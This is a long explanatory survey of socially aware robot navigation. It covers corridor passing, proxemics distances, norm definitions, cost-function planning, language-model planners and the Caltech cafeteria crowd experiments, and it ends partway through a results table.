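# Lessons from socially aware robot navigation for norm-following language-model agents

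## Social navigation, norms and language-model planners: the basic ideas

Social robot navigation, also called socially aware or human-aware navigation, is the task of moving a robot to its goal among people while respecting their safety, comfort and conventions. Early landmarks include the museum tour-guide robots RHINO (Bonn, 1997) and MINERVA (Washington, 1998). *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) recounts that both served thousands of visitors, although their software treated people as obstacles that would not react. Later researchers programmed social conventions into robots by hand or had robots learn them from recordings of people. More recently, engineers have used language models for part of the work, along with vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. Language models also run software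 agents that have no body, and people expect these agents, too, to follow unstated norms.

### A meeting in a corridor

A delivery robot travels down an apartment hallway while a resident walks toward it. The hallway is 1.6 metres wide and the robot is 65 centimetres wide. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) staged this meeting with 42 employees of a Toyota company in Japan and compared four behaviours. The robot either held its speed and avoided collision only at short range, stopped 1.2 metres from the person, slowed down at that same distance, or moved from the middle of the hallway to the left, the customary side in Japan, while the person was still eight metres away.

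All four behaviours avoid a collision, but participants rated the early lane change safer and smoother than the other three, with averages of 5.15 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness on a seven-point scale. They also rated it more polite than holding speed or slowing down, though not reliably more polite than stopping. It did not get them down the hallway any faster. One participant said of a robot that gave no sign of having detected them, "I was worried about how it would move."

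A pilot study with ten people is consistent with this. The robot sometimes kept to the side of the corridor from the start, so it was never in anyone's path, but some participants still felt anxious because they could not tell whether it might suddenly change position.

The lane-changing robot also ran 20 centimetres closer to the wall than the others, so the extra room may explain part of the preference. At a blind corner, where the robot could not react from far away, no behaviour was clearly better.

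Robots in corridors can also cause problems that counting collisions would miss. A robot and a person may step to the same side, correct themselves, and block each other again. Roboticists call this the reciprocal dance, and Mavrogiannis and colleagues attribute it to the robot failing to predict what the person will do and then surprising them with its own movement. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis add that pedestrians hesitate or give way needlessly when they cannot interpret a robot's motion (*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, 2026). Behaviour is legible if an observer can infer the agent's intention from it quickly and confidently, and it is predictable if it matches what an observer expects once the intention is known. Behaviour can have one property without the other, and the mathematics of legibility shows when this happens.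 The robot's posture also matters. In a narrow-corridor study by Senft, Satake and Kanda, 23 participants preferred a robot that turned its body as it passed them (*Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, 2022).

### What makes navigation social

The most thorough attempt at a definition comes from Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2025), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*. On their account, a robot navigates socially if it reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of the people and robots around it gets no worse, or even improves. A robot can seldom know exactly what the people around it need or feel, so they break the definition down into eight principles:

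- Safety: the robot does not injure people or damage other robots or the building.
- Comfort: it does not cause annoyance or stress, for instance by moving jerkily or coming too close. Distance is the subject of proxemics, the study of how far people keep from one another and from robots.
- Legibility: others can work out its goals, including small ones such as which side it will take in a hallway.
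- Politeness: it does not cut people off, and it might say "excuse me" where space is tight.
- Social competency: it follows the local norms for sharing space, such as keeping left or right.
- Understanding other agents: it predicts what others will do and makes allowance for it. Before passing between two people, it should establish whether they are in conversation.
- Proactivity: it takes the initiative when nobody else does, as when two parties keep dodging to the same side.
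- Contextual appropriateness: it behaves as the culture, the place and the task require.

In Francis and colleagues' account, context determines how much weight a robot should give to safety, comfort and the other objectives it pursues alongside its main goal. A hospital robot should put speed ahead of politeness when it is rushing an emergency drug to a doctor, but not when it is delivering mail.

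The list came out of a 2022 symposium, so it reflects what researchers in the field could agree on, not measurements of pedestrians. Some of the principles are also hard to measure with instruments. Damage and collisions can be counted, but comfort is defined by how people react, so someone has to ask or observe them. Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023) propose a shorter list of four properties in *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*. One is that the robot should act to resolve conflicts socially, even if this somewhat hinders its own task. They observe that most research has concentrated on the other three, which concern detecting people, not disturbing them and showing intentions.

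### Norms, safety limits and instructions

A social norm is a shared expectation about acceptable behaviour in a situation, such as keeping left in a Japanese hallway. It is usually unwritten and backed by disapproval. A norm is more than a habit like brushing one's teeth in the morning, which most people do and would do whatever their neighbours did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses this example and contrasts it with the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think it should be followed.

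Counting behaviour is therefore a poor way to find norms. The encyclopedia describes the Ik, a starving people whose members hunted alone because they had a norm of sharing and did not want anyone to expect part of the catch. An observer who only counted acts of sharing would have concluded that the norm did not exist, and a machine that learns from such counts could make the same mistake.

A safety limit differs from a norm because it guards against physical harm and holds whatever anyone expects. A heavy robot that runs into a pedestrian hurts them in every culture. Norms can be arbitrary, as when a community settles on keeping left or right although either would work equally well. An instruction differs from both because somebody states it to the agent. Norms apply without being stated, so an agent can follow an instruction exactly and still behave badly. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues,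 2026) builds its test entirely from such cases, including fetching an object without asking its owner and cutting through a queue.

For experiments, researchers need a definition of a norm that a program can score. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a public division of behaviour into what is allowed and what is not, which a community upholds through sanctions, meaning penalties or signs of disapproval that everyone can see. Forbidden actions remain physically possible, and the agent can finish its task without respecting the norm. The paper gives the example of a new employee in a care home, who has to find out where to walk, when it is acceptable to change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. The employee learns these rules from other people's conduct and from reprimands for mistakes.

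This definition suits machines, because a camera or microphone can detect a reprimand but not an expectation. But if everybody obeys a norm, there are no sanctions to observe, so Li and colleagues had to make sure that at least one simulated inhabitant broke the norm in every learning episode.

### How a conventional navigation system works

The first stage is perception. The robot in the hallway study carries four fisheye cameras and two laser scanners. A detector marks people in the camera images, the laser readings give their distances, and a filter smooths the result over time so that the robot doesn't lose track of a person when the detector misses a frame.

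The next stage is prediction, which estimates where each person will be over the next few seconds. A simple predictor extends the person's current motion in a straight line. More elaborate ones account for the person's reactions to the robot.

The system then needs a way to compare possible paths, and a cost function provides it by giving each path a penalty. Mavrogiannis and colleagues write the problem, in simplified form, as a search for the path with the lowest value of

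total cost = c(path) + λ × s(path, predicted paths of others)

Here c covers ordinary matters such as travel time and smoothness, s covers social ones such as intruding on personal space, and λ, which an engineer chooses, sets the weight of the social part. For example, a direct path might take 10 seconds and have a social penalty of 4 because it passes close to a pedestrian, while a detour takes 12 seconds and has a penalty of 1. With λ at 0.5, the direct path has the lower total, 12 against 12.5, so the robot takes it. Raising only λ, to 1, changes the totals to 14 and 13, and the robot takes the detour.

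Engineers can also impose a hard constraint, such as a minimum distance from any person. The planner then rejects any path that breaks the constraint, however short the path is. If breaking the limit only adds a penalty, the planner will still choose the path when it saves enough time. Safety limits are usually constraints. Norms can be either constraints or penalties, and the choice determines whether the robot may ever break them.

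Robot navigation systems usually divide the floor into a grid of cells, each with a cost. A planner searches the grid for the lowest-cost route to the goal, and a controller turns that route into wheel speeds, using a local picture of the surroundings. *Navigation Concepts*, the documentation for the open-source navigation system Nav2, describes this arrangement. The planner and controller run at different rates. In the set-up that *The Marathon 2* (2020) describes, the planner recomputes the route once a second. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) reports that controllers that move among people commonly need about ten updates a second or more. Many controllers plan a short sequence of movements, carry out only the first, and then plan again from new sensor readings, so a prediction error lasts only a fraction of a second.

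The early lane change in the hallway study came from adding one penalty to such a system. When the filter indicated an oncoming person within eight metres, Shiba and colleagues' planner added a penalty for each step that departed from the left-hand lane. At full strength, the penalty is 0 for moving along the lane, 0.5 for moving across it and 1 for moving against it. This is a hand-coded norm, meaning that engineers chose the side and the distance and wrote both into the system.

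A system can instead learn such preferences in two common ways. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. NormGym, for example, uses a simple reward of task points minus a fixed penalty for each sanction the agent incurs.

In learning from demonstrations, a system learns to imitate people from recordings of them performing the task, such as pedestrians' tracks or a human operator's joystick commands. Some methods copy the recorded actions directly, while others infer a cost function that gives the recorded paths the lowest values, then pass that function to a planner.

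### Language models as planners

A large language model is trained on a large body of writing and produces text piece by piece. A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. In each round, the program describes the situation, the goal and the available actions, and the model writes some reasoning and names an action. The program then carries out the action and adds the outcome to the text for the next round. In NormGym, the agent moves around a simulated café or shop. At each step, the model receives a picture and a written description of the scene, the last ten steps, and a running record of the violations it has observed. It then chooses to move in one of four directions or to wait, and revises a written guess about the hidden norm and a confidence score.

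"Foundation model" is the broader term for large pretrained models, including language models and VLMs. A foundation-model planner is a system in which such a model either chooses actions or guides another planner that chooses them. In NormAct, the model chooses the actions itself. It receives a first-person view, a goal and a list of possible actions, and returns a complete sequence of actions. This is harder on a moving robot because VLMs are slow. Cai and colleagues report that a VLM takes between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds to answer. In two seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers almost three metres. Their survey therefore defines VLM-based navigation as navigation in which the model supplies goals, cost weights or constraints, and a conventional controller keeps the robot moving using the model's most recent output. They distinguish five ways of connecting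 the model to the controller.

Norms can enter such a system through training, the prompt, retrieved rules or a separate checker. During training, a model learns widespread conventions from text and images. Developers can then train it further on the behaviour they want. In *SocialNav-MoE*, for example, Kawabata, Zhang and Xiao (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a small VLM for navigation. Training cannot supply a custom that is unique to one care home and absent from the training data.

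A prompt can supply a custom if somebody knows it and writes it down. *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that well-designed prompts substantially improved social compliance, particularly in small models. Because conduct depends on how the prompt is written, good conduct under one prompt is weak evidence of good conduct under another.

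In retrieval, a search program looks up rules that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt before the model acts. Zhao and colleagues tried this with the top five results from NormBank, a collection with 150,000 entries, and found that it helped less than a plain description of the relevant objects and their positions. Their planner's errors apparently came more from missing the features of a scene that mattered than from lacking the general rule.

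The remaining option is a separate program that checks a proposed action before the robot carries it out. *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model* (2025) argues that most systems built on foundation models lack any such logical check on physical feasibility and social constraints. Such a program can catch only violations it has a rule for, so somebody still has to put the norm into a testable form, which was also the difficulty with hand-coded norms.

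### Tested transfer and analogy

Hallway robots and language-model agents face similar problems, but a result about one may not hold for the other. A finding about robots applies to language-model agents if someone has measured the same effect in a system run by a foundation model; otherwise, the link is an analogy.

Roboticists have long known that a robot can reach its destination efficiently and still fail socially, for example by cutting in front of someone. Zhao and colleagues tested three foundation models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, for the same gap in 550 simulated scenes. They scored goal achievement separately from norm compliance, the share of trials in which the actions respect the applicable norm. When the instruction didn't mention the norm, the models achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials and complied with the norm in 24.7%. The gap seen in robots therefore carries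 over to foundation models, at least to these three in simulation.

The benefit of changing lanes early, by contrast, was found with a robot steered by a conventional planner. It seems plausible that people would also feel reassured by an office agent that announced a change to a shared calendar well in advance, since in both cases they learn early what is about to happen. But that is an analogy, and the hallway ratings are not evidence for it. A real test would put a VLM in charge of the same robot and ask people to rate the encounter. Counting how often the VLM recommends an early lane change when shown pictures of hallways would not be an adequate substitute, because the finding concerns how people felt as the robot approached.

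## Personal-space distances measured in laboratories and written into robots

Distance is the easiest part of social navigation to measure, so it was an obvious norm for engineers to write into robots. The figures they use mostly go back to Edward T. Hall, the American anthropologist who coined the word "proxemics" in 1963. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), Hall divided the space around a person into four zones:

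- Intimate distance, up to about 45 centimetres: embracing, touching and whispering.
- Personal distance, from 45 centimetres to 1.2 metres: talking with friends and family.
- Social distance, from 1.2 to about 3.6 metres: business and conversation with acquaintances.
- Public distance, beyond that: giving a speech to an audience.

Hall set the outer limits of the intimate, personal and social zones at 18 inches, 4 feet and 12 feet. Robotics papers convert these to metres and round them differently, so they place the outer edge of the social zone anywhere from 3.5 to 3.7 metres.

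Hall based the zones on observations and interviews of a narrow group, middle-class adults mostly from the northeastern United States, many of them in business or the professions. He estimated distances by eye, using measures such as the reach of an arm, and warned that the results did not describe Americans in general or people elsewhere. Later comparisons between countries support the warning. In 2017, researchers reported that people in Romania, Hungary and Saudi Arabia preferred to keep more than 120 centimetres from a stranger, while people in Argentina, Peru, Ukraine and Bulgaria preferred less than 90. Those figures concern human strangers, and the same differences may not hold for robots.

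Some researchers still use the zones to score robots' behaviour. *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) compares two planners by how far the robot stayed from the centres of people's activity, and treats more than 3.6 metres as more socially acceptable. Hall described that as the distance between a speaker and an audience. A robot that stays that far away will disturb few people, but it can't hand anyone anything, and many buildings don't have enough space for it to keep that distance.

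### How close people let robots come

In the usual experiment, a robot drives toward a person, who stops it when it is close enough, or the person walks up to the robot. Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, used both versions with 30 participants, and also had an operator drive the robot by remote control. They compared people with and without experience of robotics, and pointed the robot's head at either the participant's face or their legs. People who had owned pets or worked with robots needed less space. Pointing the head at the face rather than the legs increased the minimum distance women kept and decreased the distance men kept. Agreeable people went closer to the robot, while neurotic people and those with negative attitudes to robots wanted more room when it came toward them.

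Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire combined results from several trials with PeopleBots, wheeled robots 1.2 or 1.4 metres tall. On average, people were comfortable with a robot 57 centimetres away, measured from body to body and ignoring its arms. They accepted 49 centimetres when it was handing them something, but wanted 60 when it spoke to them or passed by. The average distance was 62 centimetres for robots with some human features and 51 for more mechanical-looking ones.

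All these averages fall in Hall's personal zone, but a distance of about half a metre is weak evidence that people are responding to a robot socially. In an older experiment that the Hertfordshire group cites, people stopped 51 centimetres from another person and 55 centimetres from a clothed, headless tailor's dummy.

The Hertfordshire group turned its averages into a sum that a robot could calculate. It starts at 57 centimetres, adds 3 if the robot looks humanoid and subtracts 7 if it is handing something over, so a humanoid robot handing something over gets 53. The sum assumes that the factors act independently, but the group had already found that some of them do not. Individuals also differed widely. An error of five centimetres in the robot's estimate of a person's position would outweigh most of the adjustments.

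How close people come to a robot can also depend on whether they like it. Mumm and Mutlu (2011) made the humanoid robot Wakamaru either likeable or dislikeable, and had it look at participants or avert its gaze. People who disliked it stayed further away when it looked at them more, and disclosed less about themselves. Gaze made no difference among those who liked it. *Spatial and Other Social Engagement Cues in a Child Robot Interaction* adds that gender and pet ownership also affected distance in that experiment.

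*Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots* (Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt, 2006) measured people's comfort when a robot passed them rather than approached them. Ten people walked down a corridor 2.5 metres wide while a robot came the other way at 0.6 metres a second. When the person was six metres away, the robot began steering to the right to leave a sideways gap of 20, 30 or 40 centimetres. Each participant experienced each gap twice and rated their comfort from 1 to 5.

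The widest gap scored best overall, with an average of 4.25. But the five participants with a technical background slightly preferred 30 centimetres, at 4.2 against 4.1. They tended to walk fast, and the bigger manoeuvre held them up. Some people thought the manoeuvre was larger than necessary, and one complained that the robot "was paying too much attention to him". At the smaller distances, others objected that the robot took no notice of them.

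Pacchierotti and colleagues took the result as a sign that people want robots to stay out of their intimate zone, but the experiment can't show that, because all three gaps were inside that zone, at less than 45 centimetres. It also doesn't isolate the effect of distance. When the required gap was small, the person's own sidestep often provided it and the robot drove straight on, so participants saw a robot that came closer and also failed to react. They concluded, much as the Toyota pilot suggests, that a robot should always signal that it has noticed someone, even if there is already plenty of room.

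A newer experiment shows that the distance depends on the robot's posture. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*, had a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walk toward 41 seated people, who clicked a mouse to stop it at the closest comfortable distance. When the robot held its arms out 45 centimetres, people stopped it 31 to 36 centimetres further away than when its arms were down. The nearest part of the robot still ended up 9 to 14 centimetres closer to them than when its arms were down, so people were not simply measuring from the hands.

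Gao and colleagues also worked out how a planner should use such results. The average stopping distance makes a poor boundary because roughly half of people would have stopped the robot before it got there. They instead estimated the distance at which only 20% would have stopped it, which ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 metres depending on the position of the robot's arms. A robot that needs to come within 1.10 metres could therefore stop, lower its arms and continue without exceeding the 20% limit. They calculated this from the stopping data and did not test the manoeuvre with people.

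### How well the results agree

*How much distance do humans keep towards robots?* (Leichtmann and Nitsch, 2020) reviews the experiments and statistically pools their results in a meta-analysis. According to the paper's data notes, Leichtmann and Nitsch had to get information for some studies by email or estimate it from figures and text. Pooling can reduce the chance variation of small samples, but it can't restore measurements that the original papers left out.

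Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues write in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work* that the review also found too little research on context. Gao and colleagues tested one contextual factor, room size, by repeating their trials in rooms 2.5 and 5 metres wide. They detected no change in stopping distance, but the room did affect people's comfort ratings and pupil size. People can apparently feel worse about an approach without stopping the robot any sooner, so stopping distance is an incomplete measure of comfort.

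Other findings conflict. The Hertfordshire group found that the robot's height had no effect on approach distance, while a later University of Nevada experiment with three heights found a significant effect. The robots and the ranges of height differed, so both results may be right. *SensHRPS* (2025), a study of comfort around the humanoid robot Ameca, also notes inconsistent results on how distance affects the quality of an interaction. The safest conclusion is that people generally dislike a robot that comes very close, and that the exact distance depends on the robot, the person and the measurement method.

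### From a distance to a cost

An engineer can write a measured distance into a planner as a hard boundary or as a soft cost that rises as the robot gets closer. A common choice for the soft cost is a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve from statistics:

g(d) = exp(−d² / (2σ²))

Here d is the distance between the centres of the robot and the person, and σ sets how gradually the penalty falls with distance. The penalty is 1 at the person's centre, 0.61 at a distance of σ, and 0.14 at twice that distance. It never reaches zero, so engineers usually set it to zero beyond some chosen distance.

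When a person stands in the middle of a corridor 2 metres wide, their centre is 1 metre from each wall. A hard boundary 1.2 metres from their centre therefore blocks the corridor to any robot, however small. Yet a robot 50 centimetres wide could get through. If it moved along the wall, its centre would be 75 centimetres from the person's, leaving a gap of 25 centimetres if the person is also 50 centimetres wide.

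With a soft penalty, the planner can still take that path. Suppose the path takes 10 seconds and another, empty corridor takes 25. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the planner counts only the highest penalty along the way and multiplies it by the weight λ. With σ at 0.6 metres, the penalty at 75 centimetres is 0.46.

| Rule | Cost of passing the person | Cost of the other corridor | Robot's choice |
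|---|---|---|---|
| Hard boundary at 1.2 m | not allowed | 25 | other corridor |
| Soft cost, σ = 0.6 m, λ = 20 | 10 + 9.2 = 19.2 | 25 | passes the person |
| Soft cost, σ = 0.6 m, λ = 40 | 10 + 18.3 = 28.3 | 25 | other corridor |
| Soft cost, σ = 0.3 m, λ = 40 | 10 + 1.8 = 11.8 | 25 | passes the person |

With σ at 0.6, the choice changes when λ reaches about 33. At that value, the engineer is in effect treating the maximum intrusion on someone as equal to a 33-second delay for the robot. None of the distance experiments measures how intrusion compares with delay. They can help an engineer choose σ but not λ, which engineers often adjust until the robot's behaviour looks right.

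If there is no other corridor, the hard boundary makes the robot stop, which is one reason robots get stuck in crowds. With the soft cost, the robot goes through however heavily the cost is weighted, unless the engineer has also given it the option of waiting. Pacchierotti and colleagues added an exception for narrow corridors. If the robot couldn't leave the desired gap, it moved as far right as possible and let the person pass.

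A distance also depends on the points it is measured between. The Hertfordshire average of 57 centimetres is measured from body to body, which for the robot and person in this example means 1.07 metres between centres. An engineer who entered 0.57 metres into a formula that uses centres would leave a gap of 7 centimetres between the bodies.

Engineers can use the same curve to train a robot by reinforcement learning. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) combines the fields around all the people nearby and bases the reward on how the robot's intrusion changes from one moment to the next. The robot loses reward as it moves into someone's space and gains reward as it moves out. If gains and losses count equally and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the robot regains everything it lost once it leaves, so a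 close pass carries no net penalty. Discounting later rewards, as reinforcement learning usually does, leaves only a small penalty.

Tests on real robots suggest that keeping a respectful distance is not enough for good navigation and is not always what people value most. *RESONATE* (2026) compares several controllers in staged encounters. ORCA and SFM-DWA kept the most respectful distances overall in crowded scenes, but each succeeded only 20% of the time in a scenario with a narrow turn. Controllers based on MPPI, a method that samples many possible movements and favours those that score best, spent much of their time in people's intimate space when room was tight, but they were often among the controllers that people liked best. In such places a robot may be unable to keep Hall's distances and still get past, and people seem to make allowance for that.

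### Zones that depend on direction, activity and company

A circular zone extends equally far on every side of a person. Mavrogiannis and colleagues' survey describes egg-shaped zones, which researchers introduced because people value the space in front of them more than the space beside or behind them. *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* supports this for robots. Its participants wanted more distance from a remote-controlled robot when it approached from the front than from behind, and it made no difference whether they sat or stood.

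To get such a shape, engineers stretch the Gaussian:

g(u, v) = exp(−(u² / (2σ₁²) + v² / (2σ₂²)))

Here u is the distance ahead of or behind the person, v is the distance to the side, and σ₁ is larger in front than behind. *SAP-CoPE* (2025) switches between a front and a rear curve depending on whether the robot is in front of the person or behind them. *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation* (Ginés Clavero, Martín Rico and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the shape with widths of 2 in front, 4/3 at the sides and 1 behind. If those are metres, a robot one metre away has a penalty of 0.88 in front of the person, 0.75 beside them and 0.61 behind them.

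A planner with these costs will tend to go behind people, which may be a mistake. In experiments where a robot drove past a stationary person rather than up to them, people found it more uncomfortable when the robot passed behind them. Mavrogiannis and colleagues also describe a planner by Sisbot and colleagues that does roughly the opposite, keeping the robot where people can see it. A shape that fits approaches from the front and back doesn't necessarily fit a robot passing by.

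Ginés Clavero and colleagues forbid their robot to come within 40 centimetres of anyone, but the zone from there out to 1.2 metres changes with what the person is doing. For someone cooking, the zone stretches sideways between stove and fridge, so that the robot can pass behind them. For someone walking, it extends further ahead the faster they go. If someone is in the bathroom, it grows to keep the robot out of the whole room. A robot has to enter someone's personal space to deliver a message, so the designers cut out a "cooperation zone" where it may stand without penalty.

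In simulation, a robot approached a person 100 times. Compared with the standard navigation software, the share of personal-space intrusion fell from 40% to 8%, even though the average closest distance also fell, from 68 to 57 centimetres. This is presumably because standing in the cooperation zone no longer counted as an intrusion. The paper presents the result as a gain in comfort, but the test was simulated, so no one could report how comfortable they felt.

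Groups cause a different problem. If two people are talking two metres apart and σ is 0.6 metres, the point midway between them has a penalty of 0.25 from each, or 0.50 in total, hardly more than the 0.46 for squeezing past one person in the corridor. A planner that adds up individual zones may well send the robot through the middle of the conversation. It would calculate the same cost for two strangers standing with their backs to each other. Roboticists therefore try to detect F-formations, the arrangements people take up around a shared space when they talk, and treat that space as closed to the robot.

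The list of exceptions keeps growing. *A Rubber-sheet Transformation Model for Personalized Human-Robot Proxemics* (Camara, El Jabaoui and colleagues, 2025) reshapes the zone according to a person's height, age and gender, using measurements from 20 people. Oechsner and colleagues (2025) consider the object a robot hands over. People also move closer when a room is noisy, one of them is hard of hearing, or they are sharing a secret.

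Distance stands in for several things people care about, including whether the robot could hurt them, whether it has noticed them, whether they can hear it and whether it is interrupting. A situation that changes any of these can change the right distance. Ten factors with two values each make 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone could test with groups of 20 or 40 people. Adding a separate adjustment for each factor avoids testing every combination, but it works only if the factors don't interact. The robot also can't observe some of the factors, such as whether a stranger keeps a dog or scores high on neuroticism.

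### Whether language models can predict the distance

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about manners, and might be able to judge cases that no engineer has listed. Researchers could test this by describing to a model the robot, the room and the approach from an experiment such as Gao and colleagues', then comparing the stopping distances it predicts with the measured ones. No such comparison seems to have been published by late 2026, so it remains unknown how well the strongest models would do.

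The nearest test measures whether models can recognize when a robot is too close to people. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (Rudas and Kuzmenko, 2026) asked three small vision-language models to sort 1,243 pictures from a robot's camera into four danger levels based on Hall's zones. Before any further training, the models were right 28% to 30% of the time, averaged over three prompts. Random guessing would score about 25%, and always answering "moderate", the most common level, would score 33%.

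The models did worst on high-danger scenes, where errors matter most. InternVL and SmolVLM recognised fewer than 3% of these scenes. Qwen recognised 40%, and one combination of extra training and a more detailed prompt raised that to 79%, but also caused many false alarms. The models also had to draw a box around the person concerned. The boxes were no more accurate when the danger level was right than when it was wrong, so a correct label did not indicate that the model had located the right person.

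We can learn little from these results about how much room people want. Rudas and Kuzmenko assigned the danger levels by hand, without exact distances, and took the definitions of those levels from Hall rather than from the people in the pictures. The three models had between 2 and 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a robot but much weaker than the leading models of 2026. They could not reliably judge closeness from a single image. A larger model, or one that also received laser measurements, might do better.

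Touch, where the distance is zero, provides some evidence. *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025) reports how people judged gestures that a language model had devised to convey emotions. Participants judged 47.5% of the gestures appropriate when the robot was to touch a person, and 65.1% when a person was to touch the robot. They described many of the gestures as too intimate or unnatural, even though they understood the emotion the robot was meant to convey.

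## Why robots stop in crowds: the cafeteria experiments

A robot that has to keep its distance from people can run out of places to go. This happens sooner in a crowd, because the robot must also allow for where people might be a few seconds later. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot either stops or makes a needless detour.

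### How the gap closes

Suppose two people walk side by side toward a robot 50 centimetres wide. There are 2.5 metres between their bodies, and one metre between each of them and the nearest wall. The planner predicts separately that each person will continue straight ahead. Because they might not, the standard deviation of each person's predicted sideways position grows by 20 centimetres for every second the planner looks ahead. To have about a 95% chance of missing each person, the planner avoids everywhere within two standard deviations of their predicted position.

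| Seconds ahead | Standard deviation | Usable gap between the people | Usable gap at each wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 2.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 1 | 0.2 m | 1.7 m | 0.6 m |
| 2 | 0.4 m | 0.9 m | 0.2 m |
| 3 | 0.6 m | 0.1 m | none |

The planner finds a way between the two people only if the robot will meet them within 2.5 seconds, even though it doesn't expect either person to move sideways. With a single pair, the gap would reopen as they came closer, because the planner would no longer need to predict so far ahead. In a lunchtime crowd, more people usually follow a few seconds behind, so the way through can stay blocked.

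### Why better forecasts are not enough

The obvious remedy is to make the forecasts more certain. Some researchers built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Du Toit and Burdick instead held the predicted uncertainty at the low level of a fresh sensor reading, reasoning that the robot would replan before the error mattered. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) accepts that this works when the crowd is sparse. In the example, a constant standard deviation of 5 centimetres leaves a usable gap of 2.3 metres no matter how far ahead the robot plans.

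But if the two people walk shoulder to shoulder, with 20 centimetres between them, the robot can't fit even if it knows exactly where both will go. Trautman generalises this into a proof. Give the planner perfect knowledge of everyone's future path, so that the cost of a robot path is simply

cost = c(robot path, path of person 1, …, path of person n)

The floor area is fixed, so as more people occupy it, even the best path gets worse. Uncertainty adds to the problem by enlarging the area each person might occupy, but removing it doesn't solve the problem.

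The proof assumes that people's paths stay fixed whatever the robot does, so "perfect" prediction means knowing exactly where people would walk if they never reacted to the robot. Real pedestrians do react to one another. Trautman points to video of a group walking shoulder to shoulder who spread out to let an oncoming person through. A forecast that included this reaction would show a gap where the independent forecast shows none.

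### Planning for people to make room

A planner can account for people's reactions to the robot in two ways. It can predict what people will do given the robot's path, assuming they will get out of its way. Trautman rejects this approach because it treats the crowd as something the robot can control, and would produce an "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous machine. Alternatively, the planner can treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict everyone's paths together, with each making some room for the others.

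His method, interacting Gaussian processes, takes the second approach. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, and here each curve is a path across the floor. The method starts with a separate distribution for each person, fitted to recorded walks, and one for the robot. It then multiplies them together with a factor that penalises closeness. For each pair, at each moment, the factor is

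1 − α exp(−d² / (2h²))

where d is the distance between them, h sets the safety margin and α the strength of the penalty. This is the bell curve from the personal-space costs turned upside down. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths coincide, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.87 at twice that distance.

Some invented numbers show how this opens the gap between the shoulder-to-shoulder pair. Suppose a small sidestep is half as likely for each person as walking straight on, and a wide detour by the robot is 2% as likely as its direct path. There are three candidate futures:

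- Everyone goes straight and nearly collides. The closeness factor is 0.001, so the score is 0.001.
- The people go straight and the robot makes the detour. The score is 0.02.
- Both people sidestep and the robot goes between them, with a closeness factor of 0.6. The score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15.

The robot takes the first step of the third future, the most probable one, and then recalculates. If the people keep walking straight, the robot lowers its estimate of the probability that each will sidestep. Once that estimate falls to 0.1 for each person, the third future scores only 0.006 and the robot makes the detour instead. The real program draws many random combinations of paths and scores them this way about ten times a second.

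Trautman first tried the method on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In ten episodes, the planner received the same start and destination as a real person crossing a crowd. Its paths averaged 370 pixels, compared with 378 for the people and 403 for a planner that predicted everyone separately. This was an easy test, because the crowd in the video had already made room for the person the planner replaced. It could show that the planner predicted the gap, but not that people would make room for a robot.

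### The cafeteria runs

*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) reports 488 runs among real people in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to cross six metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. During typical lunch hours, the room held between five and thirty people. Signs at the doors warned them about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave.

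The robot's top speed was 0.3 metres a second, so a crossing took at least 20 seconds. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, and the planner considered only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The first version was so short and thin that diners hardly noticed it, so the team enlarged it to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

The cafeteria experiments compared five ways of controlling the robot. An operator walked within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision. Any run stopped this way counted as unsafe.

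| Control method | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes, one destination per person | 89 | 28% |
| Interacting Gaussian processes, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive: drives straight ahead and only adjusts speed | 80 | none |
| Human with a remote control | 85 | none |

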